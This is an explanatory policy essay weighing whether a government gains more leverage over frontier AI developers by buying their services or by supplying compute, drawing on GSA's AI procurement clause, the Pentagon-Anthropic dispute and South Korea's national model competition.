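# Buying AI services or supplying compute: which gives a government more leverage over AI developers

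## The two roles and what leverage means

Governments regulate the companies that build advanced AI, and they also do business with them. A government can be a customer, paying for access to a finished model. It can also supply compute, meaning the specialised chips, or time on them, that a company needs to train and run its models. In either role it can attach conditions to the deal. It is an open question which role gives a government more leverage over frontier developers, the few companies, such as Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, that train the most capable general models.

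Suppose a government wants a developer to let outside experts test each new model before release, or to protect its models from theft to a stated security standard. The developer would rather not, because testing delays releases and tight security costs money and slows its staff. In return, the government can offer a contract to use the model across its ministries, or several months on a state-owned computing cluster. The smaller offer may well be harder to refuse, because a developer can turn down even a very large offer if it could get much the same thing elsewhere.

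### What a developer sells and what it must buy

A frontier developer sells access to its models, by subscription or by metered use, either directly or through cloud companies that host the models for their own customers. It needs compute to train and run those models. Training takes a very large number of chips running together for weeks or months, and each answer the model gives takes a little more compute. Google designs its own chips and runs its own data centres, while other developers rent much of their compute from cloud companies under long-term commitments.

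A government that supplies compute has an advantage in timing, because it can state its terms before training starts. A government that buys AI services mostly deals with finished models that other customers already use, and it decides whether to buy them too. However, a developer that expects large government orders may design its next model with them in mind.

A developer is also committed to its compute suppliers for longer than its customers are committed to it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, pointed out that, according to the company's share prospectus, Anthropic owes billions for compute while its customers can leave whenever they like. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the commitments at roughly $800 billion and expects the company to need still more. A developer with such large fixed bills cannot afford a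 general loss of customers. This helps buyers as a group, though it helps any single buyer much less. But the developer has also arranged a great deal of its compute already, so it needs a government's offer of chips less urgently.

### When a developer accepts a condition

Leverage here means the ability to get a developer to accept a term it would otherwise refuse, because losing the deal would hurt it more than accepting the term. Purchaser leverage comes from being able to buy, or stop buying, a developer's services, and provider leverage from being able to supply, or withhold, something the developer needs, in this case compute. Tech Policy Press' *What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy* similarly defines leverage as what a government can credibly demand because of how much walking away would hurt the other side. It takes this idea from Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who traced bargaining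 power in the world economy to positions in networks that others cannot leave without unacceptable losses.

The cost of leaving depends on the outside option, the best thing either side can do if the deal fails. Write V for what a deal is worth to the developer before it counts the cost of the government's condition, A for what its outside option is worth, and c for what the condition would cost it. Accepting leaves the developer with V − c. Refusing leaves it with A. So it accepts only if

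c ≤ V − A

The right-hand side is the most the government can ask for. The figures below are invented. They are in millions of dollars and cover one contract and one block of computing time.

| Offer | Value of the deal (V) | Outside option (A) | Most costly condition the developer will accept (V − A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government contract | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Contract twice the size, with private demand to match | 200 | 180 | 20 |
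| Free computing time, same chips for rent elsewhere at 50 | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| The same computing time at the market price of 50 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Free computing time, no chips for rent anywhere | 60 | 0 | 60 |

Suppose outside testing would cost the developer 15 and the security standard 30. The contract is worth 100, but the staff and chips it would tie up could earn 80 from private customers. The developer therefore gains only 20 from the contract, so it accepts the testing and refuses the security standard. Doubling the contract changes nothing if those private earnings have also risen by 100. The free computing time is worth less than the contract, but it secures both conditions because they cost 45 together and the developer would have to pay 50 for the same chips elsewhere. If the state charges the full market price, it has no leverage. A state's leverage as a supplier therefore equals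 the discount it gives, and exceeds it only when a real shortage keeps the developer from renting chips elsewhere.

Supplying compute does not inherently give a government more leverage than buying services. A developer with idle chips and few other customers might have an outside option of 10 on the contract instead of 80, and the government could then ask for a condition costing up to 90. In defence work, however, developers tend to have good alternatives. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) identifies contract law and procurement practice as the reason that only a limited number of firms are willing to take part, since firms that do so must pass up commercial contracts that are cheaper, simpler and less risky.

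Conditions also vary in how much they burden the developer. A limit on how one ministry uses a model affects one customer, while a security standard covers the developer's whole operation. Meeting that standard costs about the same whether the deal is worth $1 million or $1 billion, so a small deal cannot justify the expense. Some burdens are hard to measure in money. When the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its last limits on military use of its Claude models, the company objected that doing so would erode its founding purpose, and it is hard to see how large a contract would make up for that.

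The inequality sets the limit of what a government can demand, but the actual bargain may fall well short of it. In a strategic model of bargaining, an outside option affects the deal only if the bargainer would really take it. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested this prediction in *An outside option experiment*, and their laboratory results supported it over economists' older assumption that a better outside option always brings a better deal. Suppose two parties have 100 to divide and one of them could get 30 elsewhere. On the older assumption, that party starts from 30 and splits the remaining 70 equally, ending with 65. In the strategic model, each side gets 50, because nobody would leave 50 for 30. Only an alternative worth more than 50 would change the split. A government therefore gains from threatening to take its business elsewhere only if it would actually go.

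### When the government cannot walk away

The same arithmetic applies to the state. Suppose a developer's model is worth 120 to a department on the terms the department wants. A rival's model is worth 110, but moving staff and software to it would cost 10, so the department's outside option is worth 100. The developer then refuses a term worth 15 to the department. Staying without that term is worth 105, which is more than the outside option, so the department gives way and the developer has the leverage. If the department had kept the rival's model connected all along, moving would cost nothing, its outside option would be worth 110, and it would leave.

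A second vendor can therefore matter more to a government than a bigger budget. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February 2026 that his department had many other vendors to choose from, yet one of his under secretaries was still exchanging draft contract language with the company in March. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the military should insist on its terms because it depends on its suppliers, and a supplier of mission-critical AI that reserves control over lawful military uses leaves commanders unsure what they can count on. That is a good reason to want such terms, but it doesn't improve the department's alternatives, which are likely to be worse the more critical the supplier is.

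Suppliers of compute can also become dependent on a developer. A state that has built a large cluster to attract a frontier developer, and has no other user of that size, would be left with idle machines if the talks failed. It may relax its conditions to avoid this.

How easily either side can leave depends partly on the form of the deal. Under a contract, the government pays the developer, often a fixed price or up to a ceiling that may be far more than it actually spends. The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic had a two-year term and a $200 million ceiling. US federal contracts ordinarily let the government end them for its own convenience and pay only for work done and the costs of stopping, so leaving is legally easy even when it is difficult in practice.

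A compute grant usually gives the recipient a set number of chip-hours, free or below the market price, to use within a fixed period. Public schemes of this kind mostly serve users such as universities, which, according to Lawfare, cannot afford to buy or rent chips on the scale of a frontier data centre. Anthropic has far more money, with $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. A state that runs its own machines can cut a developer off at once, which would be expensive for the developer halfway through a training run, even if it could save the half-trained model and finish it elsewhere. Once the run ends, though, the developer keeps the model and the state has nothing left to withhold until the developer wants more compute, whereas a government that buys AI services can threaten to leave for as long as it is paying.

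### Refusing a deal and punishing a company

Discussions of government leverage often run together three different acts. A state can refuse to buy, it can refuse to supply, and it can use its legal powers to punish. Refusing to buy or to supply leaves the developer with its outside option and nothing worse. Punishment makes the outside option itself worse. If a penalty would cost the developer P, refusing the government's condition now leaves it with A − P, and the inequality becomes

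c ≤ V − A + P

In the invented contract above, the developer would refuse a security standard costing 30. With an added penalty of 50, it would accept anything costing up to 70. An observer who saw only the contract and the concession might attribute the concession to the government's buying power, even though the penalty accounted for 50 of that 70.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a government buyer can threaten far more of a developer's revenue than its contract is worth. After the company refused its terms, the department declared it a supply chain risk. That finding excludes a company's products from certain government systems and from contractors' work on them. Hegseth also ordered military contractors to stop doing any business with Anthropic. The company estimated that it stood to lose billions of dollars of revenue in 2026, many times the ceiling of the contract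 in dispute.

American judges have had to draw the same line for constitutional reasons. In August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the government exercises "contractual power" when it ends a contract or declines to award one, and that the measures against Anthropic went far enough beyond this to count as "sovereign power". The court accepted that the department was free to choose its AI vendor. The judge, Rita Lin, had earlier said that the department "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Even Thayer, who thinks the August ruling is wrong, grants that a company may decline the government's business.

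A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington disagreed and upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reported the majority's finding that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it saw as essential, not because of the company's support for AI regulation. Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November 2026. Whichever court is right about the law, the designation affected Anthropic's dealings with third parties, which a customer cannot do just by taking its business elsewhere.

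Legal power can resemble the supply of compute in the same way. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that developers need government authorisation to train potentially risky frontier systems, and that governments grant it only to those who submit to oversight. Those developers would have to notify the government before a large training run and share the results of their safety tests. Under the proposal, the scarcity of advanced chips would help deter secret training. A government could withhold authorisation, or forbid chip makers to sell to a given buyer, without owning any chips. Neither power counts as provider leverage here, because that requires compute that the state itself controls and can offer.

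Setting legal powers aside, there are three views on the leverage that buying AI services and supplying compute give a government. Some hold that buying gives more because, as *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues, the state selects the vendors that will build the systems it depends on and sets the terms on which they take part. Others hold that supplying compute gives more, because no developer can train a frontier model without many scarce chips, and whoever provides them can set conditions before the model exists. Sceptics reply that the leading developers have enough private customers and compute to refuse the state in either role.

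## The case that buying gives the stronger hold

The first argument for buying is the buyer's size. The US Defense Department buys more technology than any other part of the federal government, and companies that want its contracts have to meet its requirements. According to Axios' *AI policy's new power center*, those requirements can become de facto rules well outside military systems. The Pentagon can also settle a question for its suppliers with a single contract decision while Congress is still debating how to regulate AI.

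American officials talk about their purchases in much the same way. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced a partnership with the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates prices and contract terms for the rest of the government, to use "whole-of-government buying power" (CDAO, 2025). When GSA put Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT on its price list in August 2025, the head of its purchasing arm, Josh Gruenbaum, said it was looking for models with "freedom from ideological bias", according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*. In *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause*, the law firm Ward & Berry expected a contract clause that GSA proposed in 2026 to affect how contractors "develop, deploy, and manage AI systems".

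These statements rest on four claims about what a large buyer can do. The first is that it can write the specification. An ordinary customer chooses among the models on sale, but a government can publish a description of what it needs and invite companies to build it. Anthropic, for instance, offers the Pentagon a separate line of Claude Gov models. A specification can also include tests and paperwork that no private customer has asked for.

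The buyer's terms can then spread to other customers. State and local governments buy from the same GSA price list, and private companies can copy the wording. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) advises private buyers to borrow GSA's rules on model changes for their next renewal, though without assuming that they have GSA's bargaining power. This is weak evidence, since it is one blogger's advice. A stronger reason is that a developer may find it cheaper to run one version of a model than two. Suppose that applying a government requirement to every customer would cost a developer 12, including losses from customers who preferred the old version. If a separate government version would cost 8, the developer builds it, and other customers are unaffected. If it would cost 20, the developer applies the requirement to everyone. The existence of Claude Gov suggests that two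 versions are affordable for some requirements.

The government also pays repeatedly, which gives it repeated chances to ask for more. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that GSA expanded its price agreement with Anthropic in October 2026, as an earlier extension neared its end. The agreement has no minimum purchase, so agencies can stop buying whenever they like. But this also means Anthropic cannot count on any particular sum from them, and a company gives up less to protect income it was never sure of.

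The last claim is that a buyer governs how people use the model. A government can decide which of its staff may use the model, on what data and with what human review, and it can watch the results every day. A state that only supplied the chips for a training run cannot observe the model this way afterwards.

### From White House memoranda to contract terms

Three memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, set policy for these purchases. OMB addressed them to agencies, so a developer has no obligations under them until an agency writes their requirements into a contract.

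M-25-21, from April 2025, covers how agencies use AI. Before an agency lets AI play a main part in decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety, it must test the system and complete an impact assessment. Afterwards, it must monitor the system and keep humans in charge. If it cannot do all this, it must stop using the system. Most of this requires documents and access that only the developer has. GSA therefore used the March draft of its AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), to ask sellers for any information an agency would need to complete the assessment.

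M-25-22, issued the same day, covers buying. Agencies must forbid sellers to train commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's consent. They must also favour American AI and protect themselves against lock-in, for example by making sure they can take their data to another supplier. These rules mainly deprive the developer of some useful training data and make it easier for its customer to leave. Neither April memorandum covers national security systems, so they do not apply to much of the Pentagon's most sensitive work.

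The third, M-26-04, came out in December 2025 and implements a July 2025 executive order against "woke AI". Agencies may buy only large language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". A model must be truthful, which includes admitting uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete, and it must be politically neutral. Agencies must write these principles into their contracts and collect documents from the seller, such as a description of the model and the rules on its acceptable use.

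The executive order and the two April memoranda still applied in late 2026. On 25 November, GSA's guide for agencies, *Buy SI* (short for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI), cited the memoranda as current policy. According to Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, the order still limited agencies in October to models that follow the principles. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told Will that the requirement was unworkable "both technically and contractually".

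### One clause on its way to a developer

GSA's clause 552.239-7001 is the most detailed attempt to turn these policies into obligations. GSA circulated a first draft in March 2026, then published a revised draft in June in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) and took comments until 3 August. In late September it issued the final text as a class deviation, a binding instruction to its staff to depart from its own purchasing regulation. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. It stays in force until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking, which it had not done by the end of November.

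GSA contracting officers include the clause in the solicitation, the document describing what the government wants and on what terms, whenever a language model is a material feature of the purchase and will handle government data. Companies can read the terms before they spend anything on a bid, and the government learns early how many are willing to accept them. Adding the clause to a contract already in force is harder. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), the memorandum behind the deviations, leaves that to the contracting officer's discretion, and GSA's regulation requires "appropriate consideration", meaning that the government must give something in return.

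Next the agency evaluates the offers. It can reject any that miss a mandatory requirement and rank the others on quality and price. GSA advises agencies to test a system with a small group of users before making a large purchase. The government has the most leverage at this stage, because several companies may still be competing and none is hard to replace yet. If only one company makes an acceptable offer, the government loses most of that leverage.

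Once the parties sign, the clause overrides any conflicting seller terms, including the terms of service that users normally accept with a click. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from a Washington law firm, lists the seller's other main duties: it must report a material breach of the clause within 72 hours and show that it complies, partly through written assurances from its subcontractors.

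Those subcontractors matter because the company that signs the contract often didn't build the model. GSA's guide sends agencies that want Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT or xAI's Grok to a reseller. The reseller is the prime contractor, and the government can ordinarily enforce the contract only against it. So GSA requires the prime contractor to include the same duties in its agreements with subcontractors, which procurement lawyers call flowdown. If a subcontractor breaches those duties, the government pursues the prime contractor, which then has to pursue the subcontractor. The final clause passes the duties to subcontractors that handle government data and also design, develop, deploy or operate the model.

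Acceptance testing is the buyer's check that it has received what it ordered. Buyers mostly test a truck or a satellite once, at delivery, but a developer can change a model every few weeks. GSA therefore keeps the right to run automated tests of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else the government chooses. In the March draft GSA also reserved the right to keep its test questions secret, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass them. The seller has seven days to report a change that materially weakens the model's safeguards or makes its answers worse or more biased. GSA also wants agencies to have time with a successor model before the seller retires the old one. The March draft set this at 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one, but required only "reasonable effort" from the seller.

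Finally, the government can suspend use of the model at any time. If it ends an order because the seller broke the terms, it can also charge the seller for the cost of removing the system, up to 25% of the order's value. On a $4 million order, the seller would lose the remaining payments and owe at most $1 million. The government can also let an order run out. It doesn't have to prove a breach to do this, and the seller loses only future business. For a company with billions in revenue, losing future business is by far the larger threat.

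### What the sellers won

GSA changed its clause substantially between March and September, and the changes show how much of its original position a large buyer could keep.

| Subject | Draft of March 2026 | Final clause, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Political neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to make a "neutral, nonpartisan tool" | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective |
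| Suspension of use | Until the seller fixes the problem | At any time |
| Cost of removing the model after a breach | The seller pays reasonable costs if it broke the neutrality principles | The seller pays at most 25% of the affected order |
| Companies behind the seller | The seller answers for anyone who provides, operates or licenses the AI | Duties pass to subcontractors that handle government data |
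| AI used only inside the seller's business | Covered if the seller uses it to perform the contract | Normally exempt |

Most of these changes favour the sellers. GSA had also proposed a licence to use the AI for any lawful purpose and a ban on models refusing requests because of their developers' policies, which raised the same question that divided the Pentagon and Anthropic. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reported that GSA pulled back from the broad licence in its June draft, which also gave sellers written notice and time to correct a breach before the government could terminate a contract for cause.

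*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that industry was still dissatisfied, with Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objecting to the neutrality principles and to terms that might shut out open-source models. Palantir, which sells data software to the military, asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia, the chip maker, argued that duties should "follow the data, not the model's authorship", an approach the final clause more or less adopts.

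The government did gain the power to suspend a model without first finding a fault. Some critics of the clause think even the milder text gives officials a way to press a developer. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Will that it leaves "a little bit of room" for an official to try to force a vendor to act.

None of this proves that developers would have stopped selling to the government over the March draft. Companies routinely ask for softer terms, and a buyer may agree because the objections are good. But GSA dropped or weakened several of the terms that companies most wanted to refuse. Getting companies to accept those terms would have shown GSA's leverage. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were all still selling through GSA in late November. That is weak evidence of the clause's power, because the terms had become easier to accept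 and some existing agreements may not contain them yet.

### The July 2025 defence awards

The Pentagon's best-known AI purchases took a different legal form. On 14 July 2025 CDAO announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million, for "agentic" workflows across a range of military missions. In these workflows a model carries out a task of several steps instead of answering one question at a time. OpenAI had received its award the month before. The company expected its work to include analysing data on military purchasing and helping with cyber defence, according to GovCon Wire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work*.

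OpenAI and Anthropic both signed what the Pentagon calls a prototype other transaction agreement. Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes this as a binding but flexible way to pay for research and prototypes without all the rules of an ordinary contract. The two sides negotiate most of the terms, so the department can ask for things that no standard clause contains and the developer can ask for exceptions. If the department held a competition for the prototype and the prototype succeeds, US law lets the department award a much larger production contract without a new competition. A developer may accept awkward terms in the prototype agreement in the hope of winning that later contract.

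The department committed very little of the announced money at first. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that it had committed just under $2 million to OpenAI at signing. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, an entry in a commercial database of federal contracts, gives the exact sum as $1,999,998. The total was still about $2 million, or 1% of the ceiling, in the version of that entry dated 31 March 2026, nine months into the agreement. By then the department had extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027. HigherGov shows the same opening commitment for Anthropic. Comparable public figures for Google and xAI are missing.

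These records don't capture everything the Pentagon spends on the four companies' models, because staff also use commercial models through the Army's language-model workspace and data platforms such as Maven Smart System, which are paid for through other contracts. Even so, $2 million would give the Pentagon little influence over a company of OpenAI's size. The prospect of the other $198 million and a possible production contract could sway a developer, but one that doubts the money will come should give it less weight.

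A better argument that the awards gave the department leverage is that it bought from four companies at once. Two of the four agreements together cost about $4 million at signing, a low price for the ability to turn to another supplier. How far the department could do so depended on which models its staff had already connected to their most sensitive systems.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* argues that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, give a government an even better alternative. A department that holds its own copy can't lose it because a vendor changes its policy, which is a real advantage for routine work. But the paper goes too far in claiming that these models have caught up with the frontier, since the best of them are still some months behind the leading closed models. It also notes that the leading open models for reasoning mostly come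 from China. GSA's final clause exempts fully open models, whose code and training data are also public, from having its foreign-control requirements passed down to them, but it does not exempt models that publish only their weights. When the government excludes suppliers because of their origin, it has fewer alternatives and so loses some leverage over the American companies that remain.

### Can a clause reach how a model was trained?

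The GSA clause obliges the contractor to use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure the LLM [large language model]" to give factual and objective answers. Because this wording covers training, it calls into question the usual objection to the case for buying, which is that a contract clause binds only the company that signs it, and only for the thing it sells. On that view, a government can decide how its own chatbot behaves but has no say over how the developer builds its models.

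The clause includes the word "train", so GSA clearly believes that a purchase contract can cover training. But the obligation is on the contractor. A developer that sells directly to an agency makes the promise itself. If a reseller signs and the developer runs the model on its own servers, the developer handles government data and takes on the duties as a subcontractor. But if a cloud company or a software firm runs its own copy, the developer never touches the data. It would then not count as a subcontractor, which the final clause defines, as Wiley's alert explains, as a supplier that processes, transmits or handles government data. The duty to train carefully would rest on a firm that did no training. PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, had complained about the June draft on similar grounds, calling it unworkable to pass duties down to developers of open-weight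 models.

Timing is a problem even when the clause binds the developer, because it does not require the developer to retrain a finished model. "Reasonable efforts" is also a loose standard. Every frontier developer already tries to make its models accurate, and one that adds an instruction to avoid political opinions can fairly argue that it has done enough. Complying then takes almost no extra work, so the developer's agreement is almost no evidence of the government's leverage.

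Enforcement is even harder. The government can test a model's answers, but those answers don't show what data the developer trained on, who could have stolen the model during training, or what tests the developer skipped. In the March draft, GSA asked sellers for "existing commercial documentation" on matters such as how they test for bias. That spares developers new paperwork, but it also lets them control how much an agency can learn, because they choose what to write down.

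The best reply to the objection is that a government contract can influence how the developer trains its next model. The contract can outlast several versions of a model, and the government will test each new version and may suspend it. The developer therefore has a reason to train for those tests, even if the contract doesn't mention training. It will do so only if it expects enough government business to justify the effort, or if its other customers would also want the change.

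Contract limits on training with government data do bind developers firmly. GSA's March draft barred sellers from using that data to train or improve models for anyone else, and M-25-22 tells agencies to insist on much the same. This is easier to impose than a duty to train for objectivity, because the government owns the data and can withhold it from a company that refuses the condition. It is also the only part of these contracts where the state controls something a developer uses to build a model, and there the state acts more like a supplier than a customer.

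## The case that supplying compute gives the stronger hold

A developer can't train a model without compute, though it can usually do so without government data. Those who think supplying compute gives a government the stronger hold point to this dependence and to its timing. By the time a government customer sees a model, the developer has decided how large to make it, what data to train it on, how to guard it during training and which tests to run before training ends. A supplier can attach conditions to any of those decisions, see how much compute the project uses, and switch the machines off partway through training.

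Haydn Belfield, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, sets out much of this argument in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Belfield wants governments to authorise training runs in advance, because they often learn what a model can do only after the developer has trained it, and by then someone may have stolen it. Governments could enforce this rule through compute, since frontier training needs large, visible data centres and many steps in the chip supply chain depend on only one to three companies. By comparison, each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has at least six manufacturers.

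To get authorisation, a company might have to show that its planned training run was acceptably safe. The largest data centres would send usage reports to auditors. The authorities would halt runs whose developers broke the rules, for example by not giving notice. Belfield concedes that the plan would be much less appealing if developers learned to train with far less computing power, or to spread one run across many scattered sites.

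These are legal powers, but another of Belfield's proposals is closer to provider leverage. The United States and its allies would train frontier models in partnership with companies at heavily secured facilities. The companies would join largely to get access to the chips, and by training there they would adopt the facilities' security standard.

Few writers directly compare supplying compute with buying services. Belfield treats access to chips as a reward for accepting regulation, and many supporters of state-backed compute are more concerned with national independence. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) warns that foreign companies and the US government can cut off access to the best models. It proposes domestic control over where a model is trained, how it is deployed and who can use the underlying machines. That control is meant as protection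 against foreigners, but it would also give a state some say over its own developers.

### From application to withdrawal

A state compute scheme starts with a call for applications, which sets out the computing time on offer and what the state wants in return. The European Union's Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which opened in February 2026, asked for a model with at least 400 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. According to Digital SME's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge*, applicants also had to commit to open science and to complying with the EU's AI Act. EuroHPC JU (2026), the public body behind Europe's shared supercomputers, said the competition would select one proposal. When many companies want one award, they compete partly on what they promise. A state with scarce chips can therefore ask applicants to propose terms and choose the offer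 it likes best, whereas GSA had to write its own terms and then soften them.

The state then allocates the time, often in chip-hours. One chip-hour is one chip running for one hour, so 1,000 chips running for six months use about 4.4 million. The Grand Challenge instead offered up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total capacity for a year. According to FCT, Portugal's science funding agency, the prize also included support from the EU's AI Factories, centres that help companies use Europe's AI supercomputers. CORDIS reports that the Spanish start-up Multiverse Computing won 800,000 hours on a machine in Barcelona in an earlier EU competition. If those are chip-hours, they equal about 90 chips running for a year.

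The recipient signs an access agreement before it gets an account on the machines. The agreement can limit use of the computing hours to one project and named staff, and require the recipient to publish its model or report on its progress. The operator can also build some terms into the system, so that they don't depend on the recipient's compliance. For example, the system will reject a 1,000-chip job from an account limited to 500 chips.

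Once work begins, the software that allocates the chips records which account used how many and when. The operator can tell from these records if a run was much larger than agreed, but needs the developer's own records to learn what data went into the model or whether the developer tested it for dangerous abilities. A government that doesn't run the machines has to get even basic usage data from someone else. Belfield describes a method Shavit proposed in 2023, in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run.

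At a milestone review, outside experts or officials check the work against the agreement, and the state decides whether to release the next block of computing hours. If it decides not to, it closes the account or doesn't renew it.

### South Korea's tournament

South Korea has tested these steps more thoroughly than most countries. In June 2025 its Ministry of Science and ICT invited domestic companies to build a model that would reach at least 95% of the performance of the latest global models. Asiae's *Korean-Style ChatGPT in the Works* describes the terms. The ministry would choose up to five teams and give each about 500 chips, rising to more than 1,000 for teams that passed reviews every six months. Each team had to include students and submit a plan for contributing to the country, such as by widening public access to AI. The government's share of the costs depended on the company's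 size and how openly it would release its model.

Fifteen consortia applied, according to Kan and colleagues, and the ministry chose five in August 2025. Three received either 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 1,024 of its older H100s. Asiae's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies* reports that the ministry gave the other two, SK Telecom and Naver Cloud, none in the first stage because they were renting chips to the government for the project.

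| Team | State chips at entry | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research | 512 B200 or 1,024 H100 | In the third stage |
| Upstage | 512 B200 or 1,024 H100 | In the third stage |
| SK Telecom | None (supplied chips) | In the third stage |
| NC AI | 512 B200 or 1,024 H100 | Out since January 2026 |
| Naver Cloud | None (supplied chips) | Out since January 2026 |
| Motif Technologies | 768 B200, from February 2026 | Out since August 2026 |

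The first review, in January 2026, gave 40 points for benchmark tests, 35 for expert judgement and 25 for user experience. Ten outside specialists read the teams' technical reports and training logs, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). The logs can help show whether a team trained its model from scratch, because they record the error rate from the first step. That rate starts very high for a model that begins from random numbers, but not for one that begins from somebody else's finished weights. GSA, by contrast, asked its sellers only for documents they already had.

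NC AI finished last and was eliminated. The ministry had planned to drop only one team, but it also disqualified Naver Cloud, whose benchmark scores were high enough to pass, according to Digital Today. Naver had used ready-made encoders, the components that turn images and sound into something a language model can process, from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models. The ministry required teams to train their models from newly initialised weights, even if they started from an open design. Kan and colleagues say in Naver's defence that the ministry settled this rule only after the teams had submitted their models.

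The government examined how Naver, one of the country's largest technology companies, had trained its model, and removed the company from the programme for training one part the wrong way. That is a much stricter intervention than anything in the purchasing contracts. But Naver had received no state chips in that stage, so it lost the prospect of later chips and the prestige of being a national champion.

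Naver accepted the decision. When the ministry held an extra round to fill the empty place, Naver Cloud, Kakao and NC AI all said they were not considering entering, according to The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026). People in the industry told the newspaper that the project tied up staff whom companies would rather have working on their own technology, and that eliminated companies had little reason to try again. They expected smaller firms to be keener because state-funded access to powerful chips was rare.

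Two smaller firms did apply, and the ministry chose Motif, a start-up with fewer than 30 staff. Motif received 768 B200 chips. Asiae's *Motif Technologies Selected in Additional Dokpamo Call, Aiming for "World-Class AI"* reports that, in return, the consortium planned to release its model's weights, code and optimisation software for commercial use.

Motif then built the strongest model in the competition by the usual measure, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Its model scored 47, while those of the other three teams scored 37, 35 and 31. The ministry eliminated Motif in August. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, quotes the vice minister in charge, Ryu Je-myung, as saying that Motif had shown outstanding technology but rated somewhat lower on usability. The three remaining teams were to get about 1,000 B200 chips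 each.

Motif filed a formal objection, asking to see the detailed scores and the experts' reasons, though it said it wasn't trying to overturn the result. Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, reports that Motif complained the scoring formula had shrunk a 16-point lead over LG to about four points. The ministry replied that it had agreed the criteria with the teams and published them. It described its approach as a "moving target", with goals and criteria reset every six months to keep up with the technology (Kim, 2026). These resets let the ministry add conditions as it learns, but they also make it harder for a company to know what it will get for complying.

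The companies that fell short in the contest lost later support but kept working. *독파모 그 후…네이버·NC AI·모티프, 각자의 길에서 도약한다* (남, 2026), a Korean report on Naver, NC AI and Motif, describes former contestants taking their technology into defence, shipbuilding and robotics. Ryu ruled out special help for Motif, though the company can apply to other programmes. Kan and colleagues think Motif may have to leave the country to find money and chips.

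### What the chips were worth to each company

Motif and Naver accepted different terms because they had different alternatives. 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*, reports the ministry's estimate that renting about 1,000 B200 chips for six months costs 40 billion won, or roughly $30 million. At that rate, Motif's 768 chips would have cost about $23 million for six months, more than the $17 million the company had ever raised from investors. Motif could not have afforded them without the state, so it had good reason to accept almost any condition that left it able to work.

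It is harder to establish whether Motif would otherwise have refused those conditions, since small developers often publish their models to get noticed and Motif may have been happy to do so. The rule about training from scratch is better evidence, because ready-made components save time and money and Naver had chosen to use them. Naver also had chips to rent out and other business to pursue, and it took part without state chips until it left.

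SK Telecom and LG AI Research belong to two of the country's biggest conglomerates and have stayed in, though they too could probably have rented chips. For companies like these, the national title and the chance of government business may matter as much as the chips. If so, part of the ministry's hold over them comes from being a customer or patron.

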